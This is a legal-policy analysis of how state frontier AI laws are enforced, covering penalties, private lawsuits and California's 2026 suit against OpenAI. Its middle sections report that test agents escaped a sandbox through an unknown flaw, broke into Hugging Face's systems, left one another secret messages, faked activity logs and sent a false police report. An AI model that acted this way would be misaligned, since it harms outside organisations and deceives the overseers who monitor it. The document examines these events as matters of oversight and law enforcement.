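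After a catastrophe, the missing-plaintiff argument no longer applies, because the injured and the families of the dead are easy to identify. But the developer may be unable to pay them. Clearview AI, which sells a search engine for faces, could not afford a large cash settlement of its BIPA cases, so in 2025 a judge approved a deal giving the class a 23 percent stake in the company, then worth about $52 million. Damages from a catastrophe that killed thousands could exceed the resources of a much larger company. This strengthens the case for public enforcement before harm occurs, but it does not explain why a frontier law should deny victims a claim afterwards.

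### Few staff and political motives

Supporters of private suits argue that attorneys general have too few staff to enforce every law and, as elected politicians, may prefer popular cases or avoid powerful defendants.

Facebook scanned faces in both Illinois and Texas, so the two states' biometric laws offer a rough comparison. Private lawyers sued under BIPA in 2015. Texas sued in 2022, after a court had approved the Illinois settlement and Facebook had announced it would shut down the system. The attorney general, Ken Paxton, filed the case two weeks before a contested primary election. The timing shows that an election can give an official a reason to sue as well as a reason not to, though it does not prove a political motive.

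Texas then obtained $1.4 billion in 2024, more than twice the Illinois settlement. Texas has more than twice as many people, so the two sums are similar per resident. Illinois users who filed claims received roughly $400 each, while the Texas money went to the state. The lawyers in Illinois received $97.5 million in fees.

The comparison supports private suits mainly because they came sooner. Texas could rely on years of evidence and publicity from the Illinois case, and might not have sued without it. Once the Texas attorney general acted, he did about as well as the private lawyers on the amount recovered.

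Private plaintiffs have also changed companies' conduct. In 2022 Clearview settled a BIPA case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups, and agreed to stop giving most private businesses nationwide access to its database of faces. No public official in the United States had obtained such a broad restriction on the company. The settlement is the best evidence that a private right of action can do more than transfer money, but it depended on a well-funded organisation that wanted an injunction rather than damages.

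### Chatbot laws let injured users sue

The same legislatures have included private rights of action against AI companies in other bills. One is California's SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots that simulate a friend or partner. Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, two weeks after SB 53. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user to take breaks and try to prevent sexually explicit images.

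Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" because an operator broke these rules can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The fixed sum resembles BIPA's, but the injury requirement excludes people who merely used a chatbot that lacked a required notice.

In 2026, Illinois considered a similar measure, the companion-chatbot bill SB 316. The version the state Senate passed lets anyone who suffers "actual damage" sue under the state's Consumer Fraud Act, but it omits the fixed minimum damages that made BIPA so expensive. It also lets county prosecutors sue, which the frontier law does not.

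Senator Edly-Allen, who sponsored the frontier law, had filed a stricter chatbot bill in February. It would have treated injuries from a badly designed companion chatbot as product defect claims and barred operators from relying on the federal immunity for online platforms. She was therefore not opposed to private suits against AI companies in general. Another Illinois bill from the same session would have let users sue over misuse of the data they gave to AI systems.

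| Law or bill | Who can sue | What a private plaintiff must show | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois biometric act | People whose data a company mishandled | A violation | $1,000 or $5,000, or actual damages if higher |
| California SB 243 | People injured by a violation | Injury in fact | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher |
| Illinois SB 316, Senate version | Attorney general, county prosecutors, injured people | Actual damage | Actual damages for private plaintiffs |
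| Virginia privacy act | Attorney general | No private suits | Up to $7,500 per violation, to the state |
| Illinois frontier law | Attorney general | No private suits | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, to the state |

The difference in harm partly explains why frontier laws leave out private lawsuits. When a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, the victim is identifiable, and the parents can often read the conversation. But a frontier law could also include a private right to sue like SB 243's, limited to people who were hurt because a developer broke its own safety framework. None of the three frontier laws has such a clause, although no one could use it to claim billions over a late document.

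### Privacy laws as a model

The frontier laws' enforcement clauses look less unusual when compared with those in general privacy laws. By the end of 2025 about twenty states had passed laws giving consumers rights over their personal data, and none let people sue over ordinary violations. Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act of 2021, which many states copied, gives its attorney general exclusive authority to enforce it. California's privacy act lets consumers sue only over certain data breaches.

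Private lawsuits have been one of the hardest issues in state privacy bills. Washington State's legislature failed for several years to pass a general privacy law, largely because its two houses disagreed over whether people should be able to sue. In June 2024 Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, vetoed a privacy bill and gave its private right of action as one of his reasons, although the right applied only to some large companies.

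Legislators writing a frontier bill therefore had a tested way to avoid this dispute. That plausibly explains why the frontier laws leave out private suits, but this is an inference. No sponsor's statement or letter in the three states' records discussed here says the drafters copied the choice from privacy laws.

Privacy laws are also an imperfect precedent. They give rights to individuals, who can usually tell when a company has ignored a request to delete their data, so the argument that there is no obvious plaintiff is weaker for privacy than for frontier AI. Where legislatures still left private suits out of privacy laws, business opposition probably mattered more than the nature of the harm.

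### What business gives up in return

The clearest record of such a bargain comes from a California bill about rat poison. AB 2552, which Assembly member Laura Friedman introduced in 2024, restricted two rodenticides, and its first version also created a private right of action. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) objected that this right would encourage frivolous lawsuits. Amendments on 24 April removed the right. CalChamber then changed its position from opposed to neutral, and Newsom signed the bill.

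CalChamber listed the measure under "Product Ban" but did not oppose it once it no longer allowed private suits. By its own account, then, a right to sue was a bigger problem than the restriction on the product. Private suits were not its only concern, though. The same list shows that it dropped its opposition to another pesticide bill after amendments narrowed the scope, and that it remained opposed to a ban on the herbicide paraquat unless legislators amended it.

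AB 2552 shows that deleting a private right to sue can persuade an opponent to become neutral. The sponsors of the frontier bills could not make that trade because none of their bills had ever included such a right for the public. They may have left it out because they expected opposition like CalChamber's. If so, they made the concession before negotiations began and got nothing specific in return.

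### What victims can still do

People injured by a frontier model can sue for negligence in all three states. They must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and that its breach of that duty caused their injury. They can also argue that the model was a defective product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue both kinds of claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide.

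If a developer breaks a frontier law, that may help a plaintiff prove negligence even though the law creates no right to sue. California courts presume negligence if a defendant broke a statute and thereby caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. In Illinois, breaking a safety statute is evidence of negligence, which the defendant can rebut. A developer would probably answer that legislators did not intend a disclosure law to set a standard of care. In Illinois, it could add that the act denies any private right of action "associated with violations". The plaintiff would point to the next section, which preserves existing remedies.

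Causation would be harder to prove. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test for biological weapons risk but skips the test, and a terrorist uses the model in an attack. The victims would have to show that the test would have revealed the danger, that the developer would have acted on the result, and that the terrorist could not easily have got the same help elsewhere. They would also have to persuade the court that the terrorist's crime was foreseeable enough for the developer to remain responsible.

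Negligence law also excludes many purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover income they lost when residents moved away, because the leak had not damaged the businesses' property. If a model shut down a payment network, shops whose only loss was a week's sales might face the same rule.

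California's Unfair Competition Law is another route to a private lawsuit. It prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and courts let plaintiffs sue under it over violations of other laws, sometimes even if those laws give them no right to sue. A plaintiff could therefore argue that a developer who broke SB 53 also broke the Unfair Competition Law.

SB 53 leaves more room for this argument than some other statutes do. California's privacy act bars anyone from using it as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. SB 53 has no such provision and reserves only the civil penalty to the attorney general. A developer could still argue that the legislature meant the attorney general to be the only enforcer.

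Even if the plaintiff wins that argument, the Unfair Competition Law offers little. Under Proposition 64, which voters approved in 2004, private plaintiffs can sue only if they lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. They can obtain an injunction and restitution, which returns money the defendant took from them, but not damages. Only public prosecutors can seek civil penalties under the law.

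A customer who paid for a chatbot because its developer lied about safety tests might recover part of the subscription fee. A bystander injured by someone the chatbot helped would have no payment to recover. The people a frontier law is meant to protect would have to rely on negligence or product liability claims.

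## California's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI as a test of enforcement by attorneys general

California's Unfair Competition Law is much more useful to the state than to injured people, because the attorney general can sue under it without having lost money and can seek civil penalties as well as an injunction. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta used it to sue OpenAI over AI agents that had escaped from the company's tests and broken into other organisations' computers. This was the first large enforcement case over frontier AI in a state with a frontier AI law, but neither of the two statutes Bonta cited on the complaint's first page was that law, SB 53.

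### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The only way out was a service that fetched software from public repositories. Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision, found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems.

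The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hugging Face detected and stopped it. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Fewer laws apply both because no one at OpenAI had told the agents to attack another company and because there are no reports of injuries.

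### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the news site Mission Local, describes a legislative hearing on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The act lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm to people or property.

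| What a developer must report | The July attack |
|---|---|
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No deaths, and no sign of $1 billion in damage |
| Theft or alteration of model weights that causes death or injury | No injury |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no injury |
| A model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

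The act excludes deception from the last category only if it occurs during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED took the exclusion to cover OpenAI's test, but OpenAI had designed that test to measure hacking. The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local's account of a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The state could have argued that OpenAI had not designed the test to elicit this deception and so had to report it.

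It would still have had to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could have answered that agents cheating on a test were far from killing 50 people. No court has interpreted the clause. If Bonta argues that OpenAI should have reported the attack, the company can quote Snow in its defense.

OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly and told the European Commission's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. California's legislators therefore learned about it through voluntary publication by OpenAI and Hugging Face. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

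On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend the act to models still in training or evaluation, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That describes the Hugging Face attack well but leaves out other kinds of misconduct. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for four advocacy groups, mentions an agent that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, which an agent can do without bypassing any security control.

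### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the attack

Mission Local listed Senator Wiener among those who thought abandoning SB 1047 had been a mistake. Wiener said he believed the attack "would have been covered by SB 1047". He was criticizing the veto and did not call SB 53 a mistake. In July he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong, though his work was not finished.

Wiener is probably right about reporting. The final version of SB 1047 would have required developers to report an incident within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. Such an incident could be a model acting autonomously without a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls. OpenAI could have disputed that the risk had risen, but failing to report would have been harder to defend. The report would also have gone to the attorney general, who receives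 none under SB 53.

The bill might have made less difference to the penalty. Its compute-based penalties applied only to actual harm, theft or an imminent threat to public safety. The agents used stolen credentials and searched for test answers, so a court might have found theft. The state would then have had to show that the theft resulted from a breach of OpenAI's duties under the bill.

Nathan Calvin, now general counsel at Encode AI, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have led to mandatory audits. OpenAI did let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the incident, but it limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked. An auditor with a statutory duty to check compliance could not have accepted those limits. It is much less certain that audits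 would have prevented the attack, since a yearly audit might not have found a flaw that OpenAI's own engineers had missed.

### From investigation to lawsuit

Officials in other states acted first. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking the company to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the kind of test that had led to the attack. None of their states has a frontier AI law, but they wrote that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes, which many attorneys general already enforce.

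Bonta had announced a formal investigation by early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a report by Politico. He also had leverage over OpenAI through a binding agreement he signed with it when it restructured in 2025. The agreement included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review the safety of each model. It came out of OpenAI's history as a non-profit, so he has no such agreement with Google or Meta.

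At the end of September, Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court about seven weeks later.

In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation. He says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. He also says it responded to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) leads with the allegation of obstruction. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has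 yet decided who is right.

If the allegation is true, subpoenas are weaker than lawmakers assumed when they wrote the frontier laws. Under SB 53, Bonta has few other ways to see what a company has not published. He could have asked a judge to enforce his subpoenas, but a lawsuit gives him broader access to evidence because, before trial, each side must hand over relevant documents, answer written questions and produce witnesses to testify under oath.

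### What the state claims

Bonta's first claim is public nuisance, under a Civil Code section from 1872. A public nuisance is something that harms health or interferes with the use of property or the enjoyment of life for a considerable number of people at once. A court can order whoever caused the nuisance to abate it, by stopping it or paying to remove it. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older houses because they had promoted it while knowing it was dangerous. The companies had to pay into a fund to remove the paint.

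Unlike the lead, which was still in people's walls, the agents are no longer inside Hugging Face's systems, so the state has to treat OpenAI's way of testing models as the nuisance. Bonta points to other attacks by OpenAI's agents, on databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign governments' health records, and argues that any computer connected to the internet is at risk. OpenAI can reply that a risk of future attacks is not yet a substantial interference with anyone. But the agents had already done damage outside the company more than once, which supports the state's case.

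The second claim is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law. In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it was deliberately removing safeguards and missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. The state has to prove that the statements were likely to mislead the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on them.

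The maximum penalty under this law is $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53. But courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation, so the penalties for 400 communications could equal SB 53's maximum for a single violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of almost 242,000 violations. OpenAI has many more than 242,000 customers, but a judge would have to decide how many of them its statements about testing had reached.

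Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the state was seeking monetary damages. The title of the complaint instead lists civil penalties, abatement, an injunction and "other equitable relief". Hugging Face would have to bring its own case to recover what the attack cost it.

The injunction may matter more to OpenAI than the money. A judge could order the company to stop testing models without adequate safeguards, or set conditions for future tests. SB 53 gives the attorney general no power to seek such an order.

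### Why the suit does not rely on SB 53

The complaint's caption cites only the nuisance section and the Unfair Competition Law, and Barmann lists the same two claims. Snow's reading of the threshold explains why Bonta would not sue over a missing incident report, but not why he left out the rest of SB 53. Two of Bonta's allegations closely resemble violations that the act penalises. He says OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and a large developer can owe a penalty for breaking its published safety framework. He also says OpenAI misled the public, and the act prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

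Bonta has not publicly explained why he relied on older laws instead of SB 53, but the act's text suggests several possible reasons. The policies that OpenAI allegedly broke may not be in its published framework. Its statements about sandboxes may not be about catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly, and the act excuses statements that were honest and reasonable. Even if Bonta proved a violation, he could get no more than $1 million for it. The older laws allow larger penalties and an injunction, and they require him to prove less.

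If OpenAI's documents show that it violated its framework, Bonta can still ask to amend the complaint and plead the SB 53 violation as an "unlawful" practice. For now, the suit tests whether an attorney general can enforce the law against a frontier developer, but it provides little evidence of whether SB 53's penalty clause works.

Pusateri replied, in a statement quoted by Barmann, that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. There is some truth in this. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, as CyberScoop noted. The argument is a weak legal defence, because courts rarely excuse a defendant for being no more careless than its competitors. But it raises a question of fairness, since Bonta has not sued the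 others. He would presumably answer that OpenAI's agents did more damage and that OpenAI withheld its records.

### Does the attorney general have enough staff?

One argument for civil penalties is that they suit an office with limited resources. The complaint against OpenAI names eight lawyers besides Bonta, which happens to match his department's early estimate of the staff it would need for all of SB 53. The department has several thousand employees, so it can assemble a team this size for an important case. It may also recover some of what it spends, because Proposition 64 requires public prosecutors to use the penalties they collect under the Unfair Competition Law to enforce consumer protection laws.

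Technical expertise is scarcer. In late 2025 Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). He needed little of that expertise to learn of the Hugging Face attack, because Hugging Face had discovered it, METR had helped to reconstruct it and OpenAI had published its own account. A secret violation would be much harder to detect. If a company skipped a test that its framework required, investigators would have to know which records should exist before they could tell that some were missing.

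California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' reports, has recruited at least one specialist. Michael Chen, who worked on frontier AI policy at Oxford, joined the office after helping to write *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on implementing SB 53. The report argues that California must ensure that developers give the government enough information about serious incidents. Two other contributors have since gone to Anthropic and OpenAI, which probably pay more than the state office.

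New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on 17 November 2026, the day after Bonta sued and about six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in James's Economic Justice Division, would lead the unit and that hiring was under way. James has not published a budget or a staffing target.

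Besides its work on frontier models, the unit will help other investigators in James's office and draft policy proposals. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) describes a general remit to investigate harm from AI. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), a local news report, adds digital scams, privacy and, from June 2027, new rules on chatbots for children. Scams and children's chatbots, unlike breaches of a safety framework, will produce a steady stream of complaints from the public, so a small unit could easily spend most of its time on matters other than frontier models.

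The New York office that will receive incident reports got its first full-time employee in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). The office opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November. Fees from developers give it a more reliable income than the attorney general's unit is likely to have.

Bonta sued about four months after a public incident, while Texas took thirteen years to bring its first case under its biometric law. Bonta's speed shows that attorneys general can move quickly when an incident is famous and the defendant has admitted the basic facts. Finishing the case will be slower. The lead paint litigation, for example, lasted from 2000 until a $305 million settlement in 2019. OpenAI can afford to litigate for that long, and the state would have to keep lawyers on the case while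 the technology changed several times.

### Would a criminal case need more?

KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, to imagine that a foreign state had carried out the same attack on purpose. Chaudhry said this would likely violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and might lead to an indictment. OpenAI's case is harder because the federal act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and California's equivalent requires them to do so knowingly. OpenAI's staff meant the agents to attack a test system and, by the company's account, did not know the agents were attacking Hugging Face.

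A company usually commits a crime through its employees, because the law treats their conduct and knowledge as the company's. Courts have not extended this rule to AI agents, so a prosecutor would need to find a person at OpenAI who knew what the agents were doing and let them continue.

The complaint shows how much easier the civil case is than a criminal one. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. He can leave open whether anyone saw the signs, because careless monitoring would also make OpenAI's public assurances misleading. A prosecutor charging a crime that requires knowledge would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt, to a unanimous jury of twelve, that a particular person saw the signs and understood them. A judge alone decides a civil case of this kind, under a 2020 ruling of the California Supreme Court.

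So a criminal case over the attack would need more evidence from a company that, according to Bonta, is already withholding it. That partly supports the argument for civil penalties, but criminal investigators also have stronger tools. With a search warrant, they can seize records themselves instead of waiting for the company to choose which ones to hand over. To get a warrant, however, they need probable cause to believe that someone committed a crime, and individual employees can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them.

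The amount of extra work also depends on the crime. A hacking charge would raise all these problems, but the perjury clause in the early drafts of SB 1047 covered only lies in a signed certificate. The Iowa Attorney General's letter quotes press reports that OpenAI's monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. If an officer had sworn that the company was following a protocol that required constant monitoring, the prosecutor would have had to prove that the officer knew about the disconnection, but not that the officer foresaw an attack on Hugging Face. A single email might have been enough to prove that knowledge.

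Civil and criminal cases can also proceed at the same time. Florida's Attorney General is conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI alongside a civil suit over harm to ChatGPT's users.

### When outsiders find the violation

In February 2026, five months before the attack, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with a high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI had put GPT-5.3-Codex in that category, but the group said the company had apparently released it without those safeguards (Fortune, 2026).

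OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, the company relied on the safety report it published with the model, where it had stated that the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had therefore written the rule and then interpreted it when it released the model. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so the company could have removed the ambiguity openly. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

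Bonta's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing California's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The office has not announced a case over the release. It may have good reasons, since a judge might well accept OpenAI's reading of an ambiguous document. But outsiders cannot find out whether the office rejected the complaint, is still investigating it or never looked at it, and courts will not normally order a prosecutor to bring a case.

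Earlier enforcement might not have prevented the July attack. The Midas Project complained about safeguards on a model that OpenAI had released, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test with the filters deliberately turned off. Still, both disputes are about whether OpenAI had adequate controls on models that are good at hacking. An inquiry in February could have given the state's lawyers several months to learn how the company monitored those models.

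The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken a promise, and under SB 53 only the attorney general can seek a penalty for that. The law firm O'Melveny notes that anyone can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the group did not allege one. If the alleged conduct had been a crime, the group could also have tried to persuade California's 58 elected district attorneys to act. District attorneys and the city attorneys of the largest cities can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. They might be able to base such a suit on a violation of SB 53, though OpenAI would argue that only the attorney general may do so.

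Private groups have also sued under the Unfair Competition Law. On 12 November, four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want a court to stop the companies from developing new models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026.

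The groups first have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test if it diverted staff time to countering an unlawful practice, but not if it did so just to prepare a lawsuit. That ruling gives groups like the Midas Project a better chance in court than an ordinary member of the public has. Platkin LLP's complaint seeks only an injunction, but the injunction would halt an industry. This is far more ambitious than the state's suit, in which Bonta is asking for one company to run its tests safely.

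## The 2019 Facebook fine and the objection that penalties become a cost of business

Critics of the frontier laws object that a rich company can treat a civil penalty as a cost of doing business. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) made this argument the day after Newsom signed SB 53, contrasting the $1 million maximum penalty with the nearly $5.7 trillion combined market value of the five Bay Area companies it expected the act to cover. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, who thought the act too weak in other respects, told the newspaper that even a low penalty sends a message because technology companies are "very transactional". Without any penalty, she said, there would be "absolutely no reason to comply".

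AEI's *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* quotes Alex Bores as writing that his RAISE Act would ensure that "no company has an economic incentive to cut corners". A penalty removes that incentive only if a company expects to lose more than it gains by breaking the rule. In 2019, members of Congress and two federal regulators argued that even $5 billion was too little to remove it for Facebook.

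### What Facebook paid

The political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through a quiz app. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, had ordered Facebook in 2012 to stop misleading users about their privacy. The FTC now alleged that Facebook had broken that order by, among other things, letting apps collect data about a user's friends even when those friends had chosen the strictest privacy settings.

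Facebook settled with the FTC in July 2019 for a $5 billion civil penalty, which the press called a fine. The company admitted no wrongdoing. The FTC (2019) described the penalty as almost 20 times the largest previous privacy penalty anywhere in the world. It equaled 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion, or about 33 days of revenue.

Facebook's shares rose on news of the fine. In April, when the company disclosed that it might have to pay up to $5 billion, they rose about 6 percent, adding roughly $40 billion to its value (Euronews, 2019). They rose nearly 2 percent on 12 July, when newspapers reported that the FTC had approved the settlement (MIT Technology Review, *Facebook is actually richer*). *Facebook Faces $5 Billion Federal Trade Commission Fine Over Privacy Violations* (Ortutay) put the total increase in value since the April announcement at $64 billion. Representative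 David Cicilline, who led the House antitrust subcommittee, called the penalty "a Christmas present five months early".

The rise in the share price suggests that investors expected Facebook to go on making money in the same way, but it does not prove that breaking the order was profitable. Investors had feared something worse than a penalty they could calculate. "Now, the Street can breathe a little easier," the analyst Daniel Ives told Ortutay. Facebook also reported strong results when it made its April disclosure.

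### The dissents and the order

The FTC's three Republican commissioners voted for the settlement and its two Democrats voted against it. One of the Democrats, Rohit Chopra, argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) that a penalty should exceed what the company gained, because otherwise the company can break even or profit by breaking the law. In 2012 the FTC had obtained $22.5 million from Google for violating an order, more than five times the estimated gain of $4 million. Chopra objected that the majority had cited no estimate of Facebook's gain. He thought it was probably well above $5 billion, since the data had helped Facebook dominate mobile advertising, but he gave no calculation.

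The other dissenter, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, wanted to sue Facebook and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine, we should have taken Facebook to court*. Fox Business' *Facebook investors shrug off $5B fine, as critics blast FTC* (2019) cited a Washington Post report that the FTC had at first considered penalties of tens of billions of dollars.

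The majority defended the penalty partly by pointing to the FTC's weak powers. FTC chairman Joe Simons called it "all the more remarkable given the FTC’s limited authority" (Broadband Breakfast, *Historic Facebook Settlement Criticized for Ineffectiveness; FTC Calls For Federal Privacy Law*, 2019). The agency usually cannot penalise a company for a first privacy violation. It could penalise Facebook only because of the 2012 order, as Polonetsky pointed out in *Statement by FPF CEO Jules Polonetsky*. A trial might also have produced a smaller sum, and Chopra accepted that the result would have been uncertain.

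The settlement also imposed a 20-year order that required Facebook to set up an independent privacy committee on its board, review the privacy risks of every new product before launch and give an outside assessor enough access to check its work. Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that the company's privacy program complied with the order, and he faced civil and criminal penalties if he certified falsely. California's SB 1047 contained a similar certification requirement, from which the legislature removed the perjury clause. The FTC obtained Facebook's certification requirement through a civil settlement with a company it had already accused twice.

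Wilson (2019), who voted for the settlement, described these terms as speed bumps in *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*. She said the FTC had no authority to remove Zuckerberg but had ended his power to decide privacy questions alone. Chopra objected that Facebook could still collect as much data as it liked if it documented its reasons. He compared this to a regulator asking carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seatbelts instead of requiring seatbelts. The frontier laws are open to the same criticism, because they let developers choose their own safety measures.

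In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had not fully complied with the new order either. Meta disputed this.

### When breaking a rule pays

Chopra's reasoning matches a model that the economist Gary Becker published in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). Becker assumed that offenders weigh what they gain against the punishment they risk. For a company that cares only about its average profit, the model reduces to one comparison. The company breaks the rule if

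g > p × F

where g is its gain, p is the probability that it will have to pay a penalty, and F is the size of the penalty. The product p × F is the expected penalty. If the state penalises only one violation in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain. Google's penalty in 2012 would have been large enough to deter a similar company only if that company thought it had at least an 18 percent chance of having to pay.

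The following example and its figures are invented. A developer's safety framework requires a month of biological weapons tests before release. The developer skips them, releases the model a month early and makes an extra $100 million. No one is hurt. The model's training used $1 billion of computing power.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of roughly $13 billion, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about $400 billion. The table applies each maximum to the same early release, assuming that a court or regulator treats it as one violation.

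| Penalty rule | Maximum penalty | Probability needed to cancel the $100 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | Impossible |
| New York and Illinois, later violation | $3 million | Impossible |
| SB 1047, first violation | $100 million | 100 percent |
| SB 1047, later violation | $300 million | 33 percent |
| EU AI Act, company of OpenAI's size | $390 million | 26 percent |
| EU AI Act, company of Alphabet's size | $12 billion | 0.8 percent |

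Under SB 53, the developer would keep $99 million even if it were certain to pay the maximum penalty. The SB 1047 figures make that bill look stronger than it was, because its final version would have imposed no such penalty without harm or an imminent threat. The European figures are also maximums, and regulators must keep fines proportionate, so a company would expect to pay less.

Turnover is a crude measure of what a company gains by breaking a rule. Alphabet's maximum penalty is about 30 times OpenAI's because Alphabet also sells advertising, cloud services and phones, although both companies might gain the same amount from releasing a model early. The cost of computing power tracks the model's value more closely, but it leaves out the value of being first. Chopra's approach of estimating the gain and multiplying it is more accurate in principle, but it leads to arguments like the one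 over Facebook, where nobody published an estimate.

A $1 million maximum can still deter violations that save a developer little money. Suppose preparing one of the risk summaries that SB 53 requires costs a developer $50,000. If the developer thinks it has more than a 5 percent chance of paying the full penalty for skipping the summary, it should expect to lose money by skipping it. SB 53's penalty is therefore large enough to deter developers from omitting documents, but far too small to influence decisions about when to release a model, which matter more for safety.

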